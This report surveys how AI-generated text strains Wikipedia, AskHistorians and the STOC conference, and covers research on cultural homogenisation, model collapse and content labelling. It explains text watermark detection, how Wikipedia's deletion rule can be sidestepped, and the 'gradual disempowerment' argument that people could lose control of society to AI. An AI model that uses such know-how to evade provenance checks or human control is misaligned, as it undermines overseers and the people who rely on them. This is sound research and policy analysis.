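Wikipedia's volunteer editors took longer to agree on strict rules. In 2023 some of them founded a project to find and remove poor AI-generated text, but the English-language community considered a ban too harsh because some editors found language models useful. By August 2025 one volunteer who reviews new articles was complaining of being "flooded non-stop with horrendous drafts".

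Deleting a Wikipedia article normally requires a discussion, which can take a week, while a model can write another article in a minute. Partly for this reason, Wikipedia's editors agreed in August 2025 to let administrators delete some suspected AI-generated articles immediately.

The rule applies to text with signs that nobody checked it before posting, such as a leftover phrase like "Here is your Wikipedia article on" or a reference to a book that does not exist. Administrators can therefore act without working out how much of an article a model wrote, which is harder. But anyone who deletes the leftover phrase and checks the references can avoid the rule.

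In March 2026 the community went further and prohibited using language models to generate or rewrite articles. Editors may still use them to copy-edit their own writing and to translate articles from other language editions of Wikipedia. Software helps with enforcement. A filter has logged edits that look AI-generated since December 2025, and since September 2026 the editing program has warned people who paste text containing traces of chatbot output.

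It isn't known whether fewer generated articles now arrive. Brooks and colleagues estimated that over 5% of new English articles contained generated text, but that estimate dates from August 2024, before any of these rules. Repeating that count would be a reasonable test, though it would miss articles that editors had already deleted. Ilyas Lebleu, who founded the cleanup project, called speedy deletion a "band-aid" because some suspected articles still had to go through the usual discussion.

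### Moderators who have to judge who is human

AskHistorians is a Reddit community where people ask questions about history and experts answer at length. Gilbert (2026), a researcher and one of the community's volunteer moderators, describes the moderators' work in *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now*.

Reddit's voting system tends to favour early answers because they have longer to collect votes. The moderators had long removed jokes and short replies to give historians time to write. Generated answers make this problem worse, since they can be long, look scholarly and still appear almost immediately. Besides judging expertise, the moderators now have to judge whether a person wrote the answer.

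Gilbert reports that the team has sometimes mistaken real people for bots and banned them. Members also accuse one another, and once accused a famous historian who had contributed for years. The people they accuse are often learning English or have disabilities. These mistakes are unsurprising, since most people in the recognition experiments were poor at telling generated text from human text.

The team removes public accusations and lets people appeal its decisions, but Gilbert has seen some of those it wrongly accused withdraw from the community. Gilbert gives no count of mistaken bans. A count of successful appeals would understate the number, since some people leave without appealing.

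Gilbert thinks moderators are one reason only around 5% of the content on Reddit and Wikipedia is AI-generated, compared with as much as 40% on LinkedIn. That is plausible, but the sites also attract different kinds of writing. People often post on LinkedIn to promote themselves or their companies, and might use models more than Reddit users do even if LinkedIn had the same moderators.

### A conference that asks authors to explain their papers

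The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading computer science conference, faced a different problem, because some of the machine-generated work it receives may be excellent. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* notes that AI tools can now help people make progress on important open problems they do not understand. Such a paper might deserve acceptance, but its authors might be unable to answer an audience's basic questions about it.

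The programme committee for STOC 2027 expected 1,200 to 1,600 papers, up from about 800 in each of the two previous years. It based this partly on recent growth elsewhere. Submissions had risen by 50% at one related conference and by 66% at another, and at ICLR, a large machine learning conference, they had gone from 20,000 to 60,000 in a year.

After long debate, the committee adopted several rules as an experiment:

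- Nobody may be an author of more than five submissions.
- Authors must give their names and make the paper public.
- At least one author must record a talk of 20 to 30 minutes explaining the paper.
- Authors and reviewers may use language models but must disclose substantial use.

In November 2026, STOC's public list showed 1,665 papers, roughly double the earlier number and slightly above the committee's forecast. The limit of five papers per author restrains prolific authors, but any number of people can still submit. In principle, 333 people working alone could have submitted all 1,665 papers within the limit.

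This does not show that the rules failed. STOC's deadline was later than those of the comparison conferences, so authors had better models, and there might have been even more papers without the rules. The list also predates the deadline for the talks on 16 November. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, a paper without a talk counts as withdrawn, so the final number may be lower.

The committee has 99 members. With 1,665 papers, each member would have to read about 17 even if every paper had only one reader. Watching all the talks would take another 555 to 833 hours, but reviewers do not have to watch them, so the requirement can discourage submissions without adding much to the committee's work.

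### What the responses cost, and who pays

Institutions have responded in six main ways to the fact that effort no longer filters what they receive. Some measures work in more than one of these ways. For example, STOC's talks take time to prepare and also test whether an author understands the paper.

| Response | Examples | Who bears the burden | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit the inflow | *Clarkesworld*'s closure, STOC's limit of five papers, bid limits on Freelancer.com | People with good work to submit | Closure worked while it lasted; STOC's list still doubled |
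| Restore a cost | STOC's required talk | Every author, including careful ones | Unknown |
| Demand proof of understanding | STOC's required talk | Authors who speak poorly or in a second language | Unknown |
| Rely on reputation | Employers on Freelancer.com | Newcomers | Overall hiring stayed stable |
| Exclude generated text | Wikipedia, AskHistorians | People wrongly suspected, and those who use models carefully | No reliable count |
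| Automate the reading | *Clarkesworld*'s filter, AI-assisted reviewing at STOC | Anyone whose work the software misjudges | *Clarkesworld* reopened; error rates are unpublished |

A fee is the simplest way to restore a cost. In the freelancer example, charging $14.75 per application would bring the threshold back to 5%. But a fee would not replace the information in a tailored letter, which suggested that the applicant could write and had read the job description. Paying a fee shows only that the applicant has the money and thinks the job is worth the risk.

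STOC's talk is better designed in this respect, because preparing a talk is easier for someone who understands the paper. Lance Fortnow, a computer scientist, writes in Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026) that authors could get a model to write the script, but he expects reviewers would notice. In September 2026 he considered a fully generated video of an author too expensive to be a serious threat, but that may change.

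Fortnow also worries that reviewers will favour native speakers of English. STOC says it mainly evaluates the written paper, but its instructions allow reviewers to reject a paper solely because of a poor talk. This might reasonably worry a nervous student with a correct and important proof. The limit of five papers may also hurt students, because an adviser who works with many of them could run out of places.

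Publishing every submission may lead some authors to hold their work back. Researchers used to be able to submit an early result and extend it while reviewers kept it confidential. Now a competitor with a good model might extend it first.

Reputation is harder to fake than a letter. Knowledge at Wharton predicts that recommendations will become more valuable, because a professor who recommends weak candidates will soon lose credibility. This works even if a model drafts the recommendation, since the professor still has to stand behind it. But the candidate has to know someone whose judgment is trusted. STOC, which began hiding authors' names from reviewers in 2023, has also moved toward relying on reputation by ending that practice.

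Institutions can most easily justify excluding generated material when they can do without it. An encyclopedia can usually wait for somebody to write an article properly, but the developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, have a harder choice. According to an essay from the technology publisher O'Reilly, they receive many plausible but worthless AI-generated reports of security flaws, along with a few that are real. Rejecting all of them could leave a dangerous flaw in place, but finding the real ones takes nearly as much work as fully investigating every report.

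Software could do some of that work, and it is the only one of these responses that directly lets an institution examine more. STOC makes submissions public partly so that reviewers can give them to language models without breaching confidentiality. Its 2026 conference had already offered authors an optional automated review. The O'Reilly essay warns that a reviewing model may share the blind spots of the model that wrote the paper. *Clarkesworld* could avoid much of this danger because its filter only decides which stories need a closer look, which is much easier than judging whether a proof is important.

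### Can institutions rebuild their filters?

The American law professors Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey (2025) think AI poses a much more fundamental danger than too much text. In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, they argue that AI erodes expertise, cuts decision-making short and isolates people from one another. They call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions" such as universities, courts and the free press.

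Their argument is mainly about institutions that use AI themselves, so an employer that receives more generated letters than it can read is only indirect evidence for it. But the way an institution responds to the extra text can raise the same concerns. If conference reviewers let models do their reading, they may lose practice in judging proofs. The worry about isolation also has some support from AskHistorians, where experts have left after other people mistook them for machines.

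The O'Reilly essay gives a more hopeful account based on history. Before printing, a scribe took about a year to copy a book, so a copy existed only if somebody had thought it worth the expense. Printing made books much cheaper, and in 1545 the scholar Conrad Gessner complained about their "confusing and harmful abundance". In 1665 Henry Oldenburg founded the *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society*, one of the first scientific journals. Oldenburg was selective about what he published, so readers who trusted his judgement could use the journal to decide what to read.

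This history shows that people can build new filters after the old ones fail, but that doing so can take a long time. Gessner's complaint came 120 years before Oldenburg's journal. This is also a case in which the new filter succeeded, and institutions that never recovered from cheap printing would be harder to find. The essay leaves open what the next filter will be. It predicts that people will rely more on reputation, and that good work by unknown people may then go unread.

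In a response summarised in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, Andrew Perlman, another law professor, argues that Hartzog and Silbey compare AI with institutions as they ought to work, when real universities and courts often fall short of that. The cover letter study gives this objection some support, because employers could learn very little from tailored letters even before the tool. But the objection applies less to AskHistorians, which already had expert moderators. They now have less time to judge history because they also have to look for bots.

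*Clarkesworld*, Wikipedia, AskHistorians and STOC are all still operating, which is some evidence so far that receiving too much text does not force an institution to close. But they are a poor sample for estimating how institutions in general are coping, because the news covers a magazine that shuts down but not one that quietly deletes a few bad stories. Narayanan's list of 50 kinds of communication that AI has made easier is useful for finding such cases, but it cannot show how common strain is, because its purpose is to collect evidence of strain.

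The four cases also lack comparison groups, so nobody knows what would have happened if the institutions had responded differently. Even the cover letter study had one only for individual workers, not for the market as a whole. STOC could learn more from its next experiment by requiring talks in half of its subject areas, chosen at random and announced in advance. It could then compare how much submissions grew in each half, how many good papers each received, and how well authors answered questions at the conference.

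## Studies of how machine-generated media change human culture

*Clarkesworld* and STOC could detect their problem by counting submissions. A change in a whole culture is harder to notice because no editor or committee receives everything the culture produces. Researchers have to compare many items to find such a change, and they often study whether people who use the same few models begin to write and speak more alike.

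### Variation, transmission and selection

*Machine culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) defines culture as information that people learn from one another and that can affect how they behave. Culture evolves roughly as species do. People produce different versions of a song, a recipe or a belief (variation), pass them on (transmission), and adopt some more often than others (selection). The paper argues that machines now take part in all three processes.

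Their best-documented example of variation comes from the board game Go. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, partly with a move that it estimated a human player had a 1 in 10,000 chance of making. Professional play had barely improved since 1950, as measured by a later program, but it improved sharply after the match. Players copied some of AlphaGo's moves and began making others that neither people nor AlphaGo had played before.

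Chatbots are an example of transmission. A student who asks one about the French Revolution learns what people have written about it, but with the model's own tendencies and biases mixed in. Recommender systems, which choose what to show each user of a website, are an example of selection. On X, formerly Twitter, the "who to follow" suggestions mainly helped accounts that were already the most popular.

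Go is an unusually favourable case because every game has a winner and players soon learn whether a new move works. A new turn of phrase or way of telling a story has no such test.

### Why every item can look fine

Suppose a model writes 1,000 children's stories set in hospitals and makes the doctor a man in 950 of them. A parent who reads one story will probably find a male doctor, and nothing about that is unusual. The distortion shows up only across the collection, so reading the one story more carefully would not reveal it.

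Small losses can also add up. If a model has a 5% chance of dropping a particular local detail each time it retells a folk tale, each version will look much like the last, but the detail has about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of surviving 20 retellings. Brinkmann and colleagues note that biases tend to grow stronger as people or machines repeatedly pass culture on.

The meaning of an item can change while the item stays the same. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (Jansson, 2026) gives the example of ripped jeans, which have suggested poverty, punk rebellion and fashion at different times. Similarly, tailored cover letters on Freelancer.com became less informative to employers once any worker could generate one.

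To notice such changes, an overseer needs a baseline, such as an older collection or what people would have produced without the machine. Experiments can provide the second.

### Stories that resemble one another

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, had 293 people write eight-sentence stories. Some worked alone, and others could ask GPT-4 for one idea or for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories. Writers with access to five ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness (suitability for readers and publishers) than those working alone. The writers who had done worst on an earlier creativity test gained the most.

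But the stories by writers with access to AI ideas were more alike. Doshi and Hauser used a language model to convert each story into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compared each list with the average of the others in its group. On a scale from 0 to 100, access to one idea raised similarity by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72.

Some later papers describe the first result as a 10.7% rise in similarity, but that percentage is the 0.87-point increase divided by the range of scores among the unaided stories. Similarity rose by only about 1%, from roughly 90 to 91. The increase is still not negligible, because nearly all the stories had similar scores to begin with. The published standard errors imply a shift of about half a standard deviation, which someone who read only two or three stories would probably miss.

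Doshi and Hauser compare writers' use of AI to a social dilemma, in which each writer does better by asking for ideas but readers get a narrower range of stories. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) pooled six experiments with 1,017 participants and found that AI help reduced diversity by 0.86 standard deviations on average, or 0.66 without one extreme result. The direction of the effect seems fairly reliable, but the six experiments come from only four studies.

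The loss of diversity may come more from everyone using a model in the same way than from using a model at all. Doshi and Hauser's software sent GPT-4 the same request for each writer. In *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, Wan and Kalman (2025) repeated the experiment with ideas from ten different AI personas and found no loss of diversity in the 97 stories they analysed.

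Wan and Kalman's experiment had only a 55% chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed, so on its own it is weak evidence that AI help is harmless. But its estimates make a loss as large as Doshi and Hauser's unlikely. With one idea, similarity changed by −0.49 points (95% interval roughly −1.4 to 0.4), which excludes Doshi and Hauser's figure of 0.87. The characters may explain the difference, but Wan and Kalman also used a newer model. Their result shows what a careful designer can achieve, but it does not show what happens when millions of people type similar requests into the same chatbot.

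### How variety changes as more people use a model

*Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens as more people adopt the same model. In one task, participants explained why stars were disappearing from the sky one by one. The explanations from people working alone included an artist erasing an illusion, a cloud crossing the galaxy and aliens draining energy from the stars. The model's explanations included a sheet of dark matter, a living sheet of organisms resembling dark matter, and a living wave of dark matter.

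Nguyen and colleagues measure variety as the average difference between two answers picked at random. If a share *x* of people use the model, the chance that both answers come from users is x², the chance that neither does is (1 − x)², and the chance of one of each is 2x(1 − x). Variety is therefore

V = (1 − x)² · H + x² · M + 2x(1 − x) · B

where *H* is the average difference between two unaided answers, *M* between two answers written with the model, and *B* between one of each. Suppose *H* is 0.60 and *M* is 0.30. The result then depends on *B*:

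| Share of people using the model | Variety if B = 0.60 | Variety if B = 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 10% | 0.597 | 0.615 |
| 25% | 0.581 | 0.619 |
| 50% | 0.525 | 0.575 |
| 100% | 0.300 | 0.300 |

If *B* is 0.60, the first tenth of users reduce variety by just 0.5%, although universal use would halve it. If *B* is 0.70, variety increases at first, because the model's answers differ from what people usually write. An early survey could therefore show little harm, or even a benefit, from a technology that would greatly reduce variety if everyone used it.

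This may help explain a result that seems to contradict the others. *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025) compared networks of people, of AI systems, and of both as they created stories over repeated rounds. The AI-only network began with the most diverse stories but lost diversity over time. The mixed network began near the human network's level, gained the most diversity, and ended with the most diverse stories.

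The effect on variety also depends on how people use a model. In the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, variety fell most when people copied the model's answers. When the model offered ideas and people wrote the final text themselves, variety with everyone using AI was higher than without AI for scientific hypotheses and only slightly lower for stories. Using five models and many invented characters also helped in most cases. But Nguyen and colleagues simulated adoption by mixing answers from separate groups, so they did not observe people choosing whether to use AI. The people who would choose it may already write more alike than others.

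### Writing suggestions and Western styles

Average similarity does not show whose style writers are moving towards. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) reports an experiment in which 60 people in India and 58 in the United States wrote short English texts about a favourite food, a celebrity and a festival, and an email asking for leave. About half saw suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed.

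Suggestions raised the average similarity between Indian and American texts from 0.48 to 0.54, on a scale where identical texts score 1. They moved Indian texts towards unaided American ones more than they moved American texts towards unaided Indian ones. They also reduced a program's accuracy at identifying a writer's country from 90.6% to 83.5% overall, and from 82.9% to 60% on the emails, which contained few obvious clues such as the names of dishes.

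AI suggestions can make writing about a culture less specific without introducing errors. In describing Diwali, a Hindu festival, one person writing alone mentioned worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps. Another, who accepted AI suggestions, wrote of "family gatherings and joyous celebrations", which is accurate but could describe almost any festival.

It is less clear whether suggestions changed what people chose to write about. The model always suggested Christmas first as a favourite festival, but only 14% of Indian writers with suggestions chose it, compared with 12.5% of those without. The statistical tests of similarity also treat thousands of pairs of texts as independent, although only 118 people wrote the texts, so those results are less certain than they appear.

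Using a model from another country may not restore the missing variety. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, gave psychological tests to American and Chinese models. Only 7 of the 18 measures showed the same differences between the models as between Americans and East Asians. On some emotional tasks, the models gave almost uniformly cheerful answers, which Hu and colleagues attribute to the training that makes them helpful assistants. The study compared models from only one company in each country, so it does not show that all Chinese models resemble American ones.

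### Chatbot words in human speech

People might copy a model's style into a document without changing how they themselves write or talk. English news articles used "additionally" 48.7% more often in 2023–24 than in 2020–21, according to *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026). Reporters may have picked up the word, or some of them may just have pasted in generated text.

Unscripted speech largely avoids this problem. For *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024), which now includes data up to April 2026, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues transcribed podcasts and used software to select the 824,634 episodes with spontaneous conversation. They also had GPT models edit texts from before ChatGPT and noted which words became more common. "Delve" was at or near the top of the list for the early models.

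To estimate how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT, Yakura and colleagues used a method called synthetic control. They combined other words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids, and chose the weights so that the combination followed the use of "delve" closely before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. If *y* is the share of episodes that contain "delve" in a given month, *yⱼ* the share that contain comparison word *j*, and *wⱼ* its weight, the estimated effect is

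y − (w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + …)

In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was about 44% more common than this estimate 13 to 18 months after the release, with a 95% interval of 22% to 63%. The researchers then looked for other explanations in several ways:

- They repeated the calculation for the comparison words, and hardly any showed a change as large relative to their earlier fluctuations.
- They pretended that ChatGPT had come out on 28 earlier dates, and found almost no average rise in the words it favours.
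- They examined the 36 words that the GPT models favoured most, and 28 of them became more common.

These checks make it unlikely that "delve" was becoming fashionable anyway, but they do not show that everyone began to talk like ChatGPT. Use of "delve" rose by only 9% in a sample from all kinds of podcasts and fell by 7% in sports podcasts. Some speakers may also have used ChatGPT to prepare what they said.

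An experiment with 496 people showed that a short conversation with a chatbot can change a person's choice of words. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures aloud and used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 participants had noticed the pattern in the chatbot's word choice. People also pick up words from one another this way, but a popular chatbot talks to millions of people. The experiment did not test whether the effect lasts for days or weeks.

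Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, found a smaller change in 1,326 episodes of science and technology podcasts. Words associated with AI became about 23% more common after 2022, while their synonyms hardly changed in frequency. Anderson and colleagues do not draw a conclusion about the cause. They chose the words partly because they had become more common in writing since ChatGPT's release, so some may have been spreading for other reasons. Yakura and colleagues avoided this weakness by choosing words that models use disproportionately often.

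Use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024, and by early 2026 people in science and technology podcasts used the word 15% less than the comparison predicted. By then many people had heard that "delve" was a sign of AI, and OpenAI's newer models used it less. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" received less attention and stayed more common. This suggests that people and developers can reverse a cultural change once they know about it. A gradual change in what people find funny or polite would be harder to discover, because it is harder to count than a word.

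### Model collapse

Models also learn from text that other models have generated. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that this can cause "model collapse", in which each generation of models loses more of the variety in the original data. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new model on the previous one's output. By the ninth generation, a passage that began with medieval church architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

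Chance alone can cause part of this loss. Suppose a model learns from 100 stories, one of which is about lighthouse keepers, and writes 100 new stories, each with a 1% chance of being about lighthouse keepers. The chance that no new story is about them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. In that case, a second model that learns only from the new stories will never write about lighthouse keepers, and neither will any model after it. If some of the new stories are about lighthouse keepers, the topic can still be lost in the same way in the next round.

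| Generations | Chance that lighthouse keepers have disappeared |
|---|---|
| 1 | 37% |
| 2 | 53% |
| 5 | 73% |
| 10 | 84% |

If 20 of the original stories each had a unique subject, only about three of those subjects would remain after ten generations. The number of unusual stories might not fall, because the surviving subjects would become more common. Real models often lose variety faster because they tend to favour likely outputs over rare ones.

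The important assumption is that each generation throws away the older material. In 2024 Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues studied what happens when developers keep it and add generated data alongside. In a simple statistical model, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations if new data replace old data. If the data accumulate, the error after *n* generations is at most the first generation's error multiplied by

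1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

This sum never exceeds about 1.64, however many generations there are. The researchers saw the same pattern with small language models and image models. Shumailov and colleagues had also found that keeping 10% of the original data greatly reduced the damage. In the example, the lighthouse story would stay in the collection, but after ten generations it would be one of 1,100 stories if no model ever repeated it.

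Developers who keep old human data can therefore avoid collapse, even though about a quarter of web pages now contain text that models generated or edited. Collecting new human data that models have not influenced is harder. Yakura and colleagues argue that human language can no longer serve as an independent reference point, because people repeat the models' words even when they speak without help. The finding covers a few dozen words that models favour, which are a small part of a language, so it is a reason to watch for a slow loss of variety but not evidence that one is under way.

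### A social network for AI agents

In January 2026 the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a discussion site where AI agents could post and people could only watch. Agents soon appeared to be debating their own consciousness and founding a religion, which seemed to many observers like the start of a culture without people.

The conversations were shallower than the most famous posts suggested. David Holtz of Columbia University analysed the first three and a half days, when about 6,000 agents were active. More than 93% of comments received no reply, and about a third of all messages were exact duplicates. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that agents hardly adapted to one another.

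Much of the activity also seems to have been under human direction. Researchers at the security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people owned the site's 1.5 million registered agents, and that nothing prevented a person from posting as an agent. In *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), Ning Li used the timing of posts to estimate how often people intervened. Agents running on their own checked the site at regular intervals, while prompts from a person came irregularly. The measure was

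variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

An agent that posts every four hours scores close to zero. Li classed about 15% of active agents as autonomous and 55% as influenced by people, and traced none of the six best-known episodes to a clearly autonomous agent. Timing is an imperfect guide to autonomy because a broken connection can make an autonomous agent post irregularly, and an agent that posts at perfectly regular intervals may still be playing a character its owner wrote.

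Moltbook is therefore weak evidence that agents can develop a culture of their own, but machines can affect people without one. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a few bots that behaved randomly helped groups of people coordinate significantly better.

### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit and colleagues set out a more far-reaching concern in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that people could lose control of their societies without any AI system rebelling or any developer making an obvious mistake. The argument runs roughly as follows:

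1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and songs need people to write them and sing them.
2. AI systems may come to do these jobs better or more cheaply, which would weaken that dependence.
3. Anyone who refuses to use them risks losing to a competitor, so each replacement can make sense to the person who decides on it.
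4. Losses in one area can spread. Companies that no longer need workers can pay for media that persuade voters to accept further automation.
5. By the time people want to reverse the process, they may no longer have enough influence to do so.

Until now, culture could spread only through people, which gave them some protection from harmful practices. A practice that seriously harmed everyone who adopted it tended to die out with them. If machines write stories, choose which ones to promote and learn from the results, a story could spread without benefiting or even interesting anyone.

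A small calculation shows what the argument depends on. Suppose people make a share *h* of the decisions about what to pass on, and machines make the rest. People are 10 percentage points more likely to pass on story A than story B, and machines are *m* points more likely to pass on B. Story A spreads faster if

10h > m(1 − h)

If *m* is also 10, people need to make more than half of the decisions for A to win, but if *m* is 2, they need to make more than one-sixth. So the danger depends on both how many decisions the machines make and how far those decisions differ from people's.

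There is little evidence so far that people have lost this influence. Machine-generated music makes up about half of uploads to Deezer on peak days but only 1% to 3% of streams, and podcast speakers used "delve" less after it became known as a sign of AI. But people do not always select what is good for them. Brinkmann and colleagues point out that platforms earn money from attention, so their systems may promote posts that provoke outrage because people click on them.

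The argument is also hard to test, because each early step would look like ordinary automation. Its weakest point is probably the assumption that people will not use capable AI systems to notice the change and organise against it. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to make this difficult. But companies and countries have sometimes agreed to limit competition, and the argument does not show that they would fail to do so this time.

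### Models as cultural technologies

Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argued in *Science* in 2025 that people should think of large models as cultural and social technologies, like writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, rather than as agents with minds of their own. These technologies let people use information that others have gathered. A market price is an incomplete summary of what many buyers and sellers know, and a language model is an incomplete summary of what many people have written.

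Earlier technologies of this kind caused serious harm, and societies responded with editors, libraries, labour laws and regulators. On this view, the important questions are who controls the models, who benefits from them and which new institutions they require. Much of the evidence on sameness fits this view. In the story experiments, the loss of variety depended on how designers set up the model, which they can change.

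The comparison with print is weaker as an argument that societies will manage again. A printing press could not write a book or decide which books to print, and people had more than a century to adapt to it. Kulveit and colleagues could accept that models resemble markets and still worry that such systems may stop depending on people. The comparison would become less useful if agents wrote, chose and traded for one another.

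Evans has since gone further. In *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, 2026), he and his coauthors still call AI systems a cultural and social technology but expect them to change culture in unprecedented ways. They also suggest that better models may make a culture easier to describe but harder to predict, because the models that researchers use to study it are also changing it. They draw an analogy to the uncertainty principle in physics. The problem is a practical one, since a model that has learned from bland stories might be poor at detecting whether stories are becoming blander.

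Researchers can reduce this problem by using the same instruments throughout a study. Yakura and colleagues noticed that "um" suddenly became more common in YouTube's automatic transcripts around May 2020, probably because YouTube had changed its software rather than because people hesitated more. They therefore transcribed every recording themselves with the same model.

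## Labels, laws and other ways of overseeing machine-shaped culture

Researchers who find that a culture is becoming less varied can publish the result, but they usually have no power to act on it. Governments and platforms have some power, but so far they have used it mostly on individual items, by requiring or adding marks that identify them as machine-generated.

### Labels, signed records and watermarks

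A visible label is a notice on or beside an item, such as the words "AI-generated" under a video. The platform or the person who posts the video adds it. Viewers need no special software to read it, but they have to trust whoever decided that a machine made the video.

A signed provenance record is harder to fake. Many of these records follow Content Credentials, a standard from a coalition of technology and media companies called C2PA. It works roughly like this:

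1. When a camera or an image generator saves a picture, it also saves a record of what produced the picture and a short code calculated from the picture's data. Changing a single pixel would change the code.
2. The company behind the camera or generator signs the record with a secret key.
3. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, then recalculate the code to confirm that the record belongs to this picture.

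If both checks succeed, the picture has not changed since the company signed it. This is strong evidence of where the picture came from, but not that it shows what someone claims, since a real photograph of somebody else's cracked phone could carry a valid signature. A missing record is even less informative, because most human-made pictures have none. Susser, Thickstun and Vidan point out in *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) that people could treat a missing record as suspicious only if human-made items carried records too.

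A watermark is a hidden pattern in the item itself. In one well-known method for text, which John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, the software uses a secret key and the preceding token to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" halves that look random. It then makes every green token slightly more likely. In the earlier sentence about the council, the probability of "approve" might rise from 0.5 to 0.6 because it is green.

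A reader would notice nothing, but someone with the key can count the green tokens. About half the tokens in an unmarked text are green by chance. If *g* of *n* tokens are green, the count exceeds chance by

z = (g − n/2) / (√n / 2)

standard deviations. If 140 of 200 tokens are green, *z* is 5.7, and an unmarked text would do this less than once in 100 million times. If 14 of 20 are green, the share is the same, but *z* is only 1.8 and an unmarked text would do this about 6% of the time.

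Watermarks are weak evidence about short texts and about text that gives a model little choice of words, such as computer code. Pictures and sound leave more room for a pattern. Developers can make watermark checks produce fewer false alarms than ordinary AI detectors, because they chose the pattern and don't have to guess what generated text looks like.

Detectors are limited mainly because each recognises only the watermarks it was built for. The EBU, an alliance of public broadcasters, reviewed the detectors that companies offered in summer 2026 and found that those from Google, OpenAI, Meta and TikTok mostly recognise content made with their owners' tools. Someone with a suspicious picture may have to try several detectors, and even if none finds a watermark, the picture could have come from a model that doesn't add one. Google and OpenAI now use the same watermark, SynthID, which should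 reduce the need to try several detectors.

### How often platforms show the marks

Indicator, an online publication that investigates digital deception, tested platforms' labelling by posting AI-generated images and videos. In October 2025, five platforms labelled 169 of its 516 posts (33%). Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 new items. For *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) uploaded 17 files from ten popular generators to four platforms in September.

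| Platform | Labelled in March 2026 | Labelled in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn and Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| YouTube | About 50% | 63% |
| TikTok | About 33% | 59% |
| Instagram | 14% | 82% |
| X | Not tested | 41% |

The results suggest that labelling improved, but the tests used different generators, and 17 files are too few for precise rates. Six of Instagram's 14 September labels and one of YouTube's five also seem to have appeared only in the post's description, which takes a click or two to open. Not counting those labels, the four platforms labelled 29 of 59 uploads.

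Missing marks explain few of these failures, because 15 of the 17 files carried marks that software could read. Andy Parsons of Adobe, who works on Content Credentials, told Indicator that many platforms read the records but sometimes use them only internally. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded the files they had posted, most of the marks had disappeared, apart from those that Google's and OpenAI's tools detect, so anyone who shared the downloaded files elsewhere would pass on less information about where they came from.

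The files in these tests came straight from the generators, but people who want to deceive others may remove the marks. Rijsbosch and colleagues also examined 500 public posts by hand. Among posts found by searching for words such as "flood", "war" and "Trump", they identified 43 deepfakes, of which 14 (33%) had a platform label. With only 43 cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 20% to 47%. The researchers counted only posts with clear signs of generation, so they probably missed the most convincing fakes.

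Labels can also be wrong. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found that 13 social media platforms mention automatic labelling in their policies, but only two, Pinterest and Vimeo, let people appeal when the platform labels human-made work as AI-generated. YouTube has since begun letting creators remove labels that its internal detector added.

### What labels do to belief

Labels generally make people more sceptical, but not always of the right things. In two experiments, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues showed 7,579 Americans misleading AI-generated images. Every label they tested reduced belief in the claims that came with the images, but labels that only mentioned AI hardly changed people's stated willingness to engage with the posts.

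Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi tested headlines with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated headlines as less accurate when they were labeled "AI-generated", whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or a model had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of a "false" label. Participants apparently took the "AI-generated" label to mean that a model had written the whole article without supervision.

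Some extra caution about labelled news is reasonable, because false or unsupported claims were much more common in articles the newspaper audit classed as AI-generated. But a label doesn't help readers decide which labelled articles to distrust, and it could lead them to ignore an accurate storm warning.

A label may also fail to undo the effect of what people have seen. Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky showed participants a deepfake video of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Many still relied on the confession when judging guilt, even if they had read and believed a warning that the video was fake.

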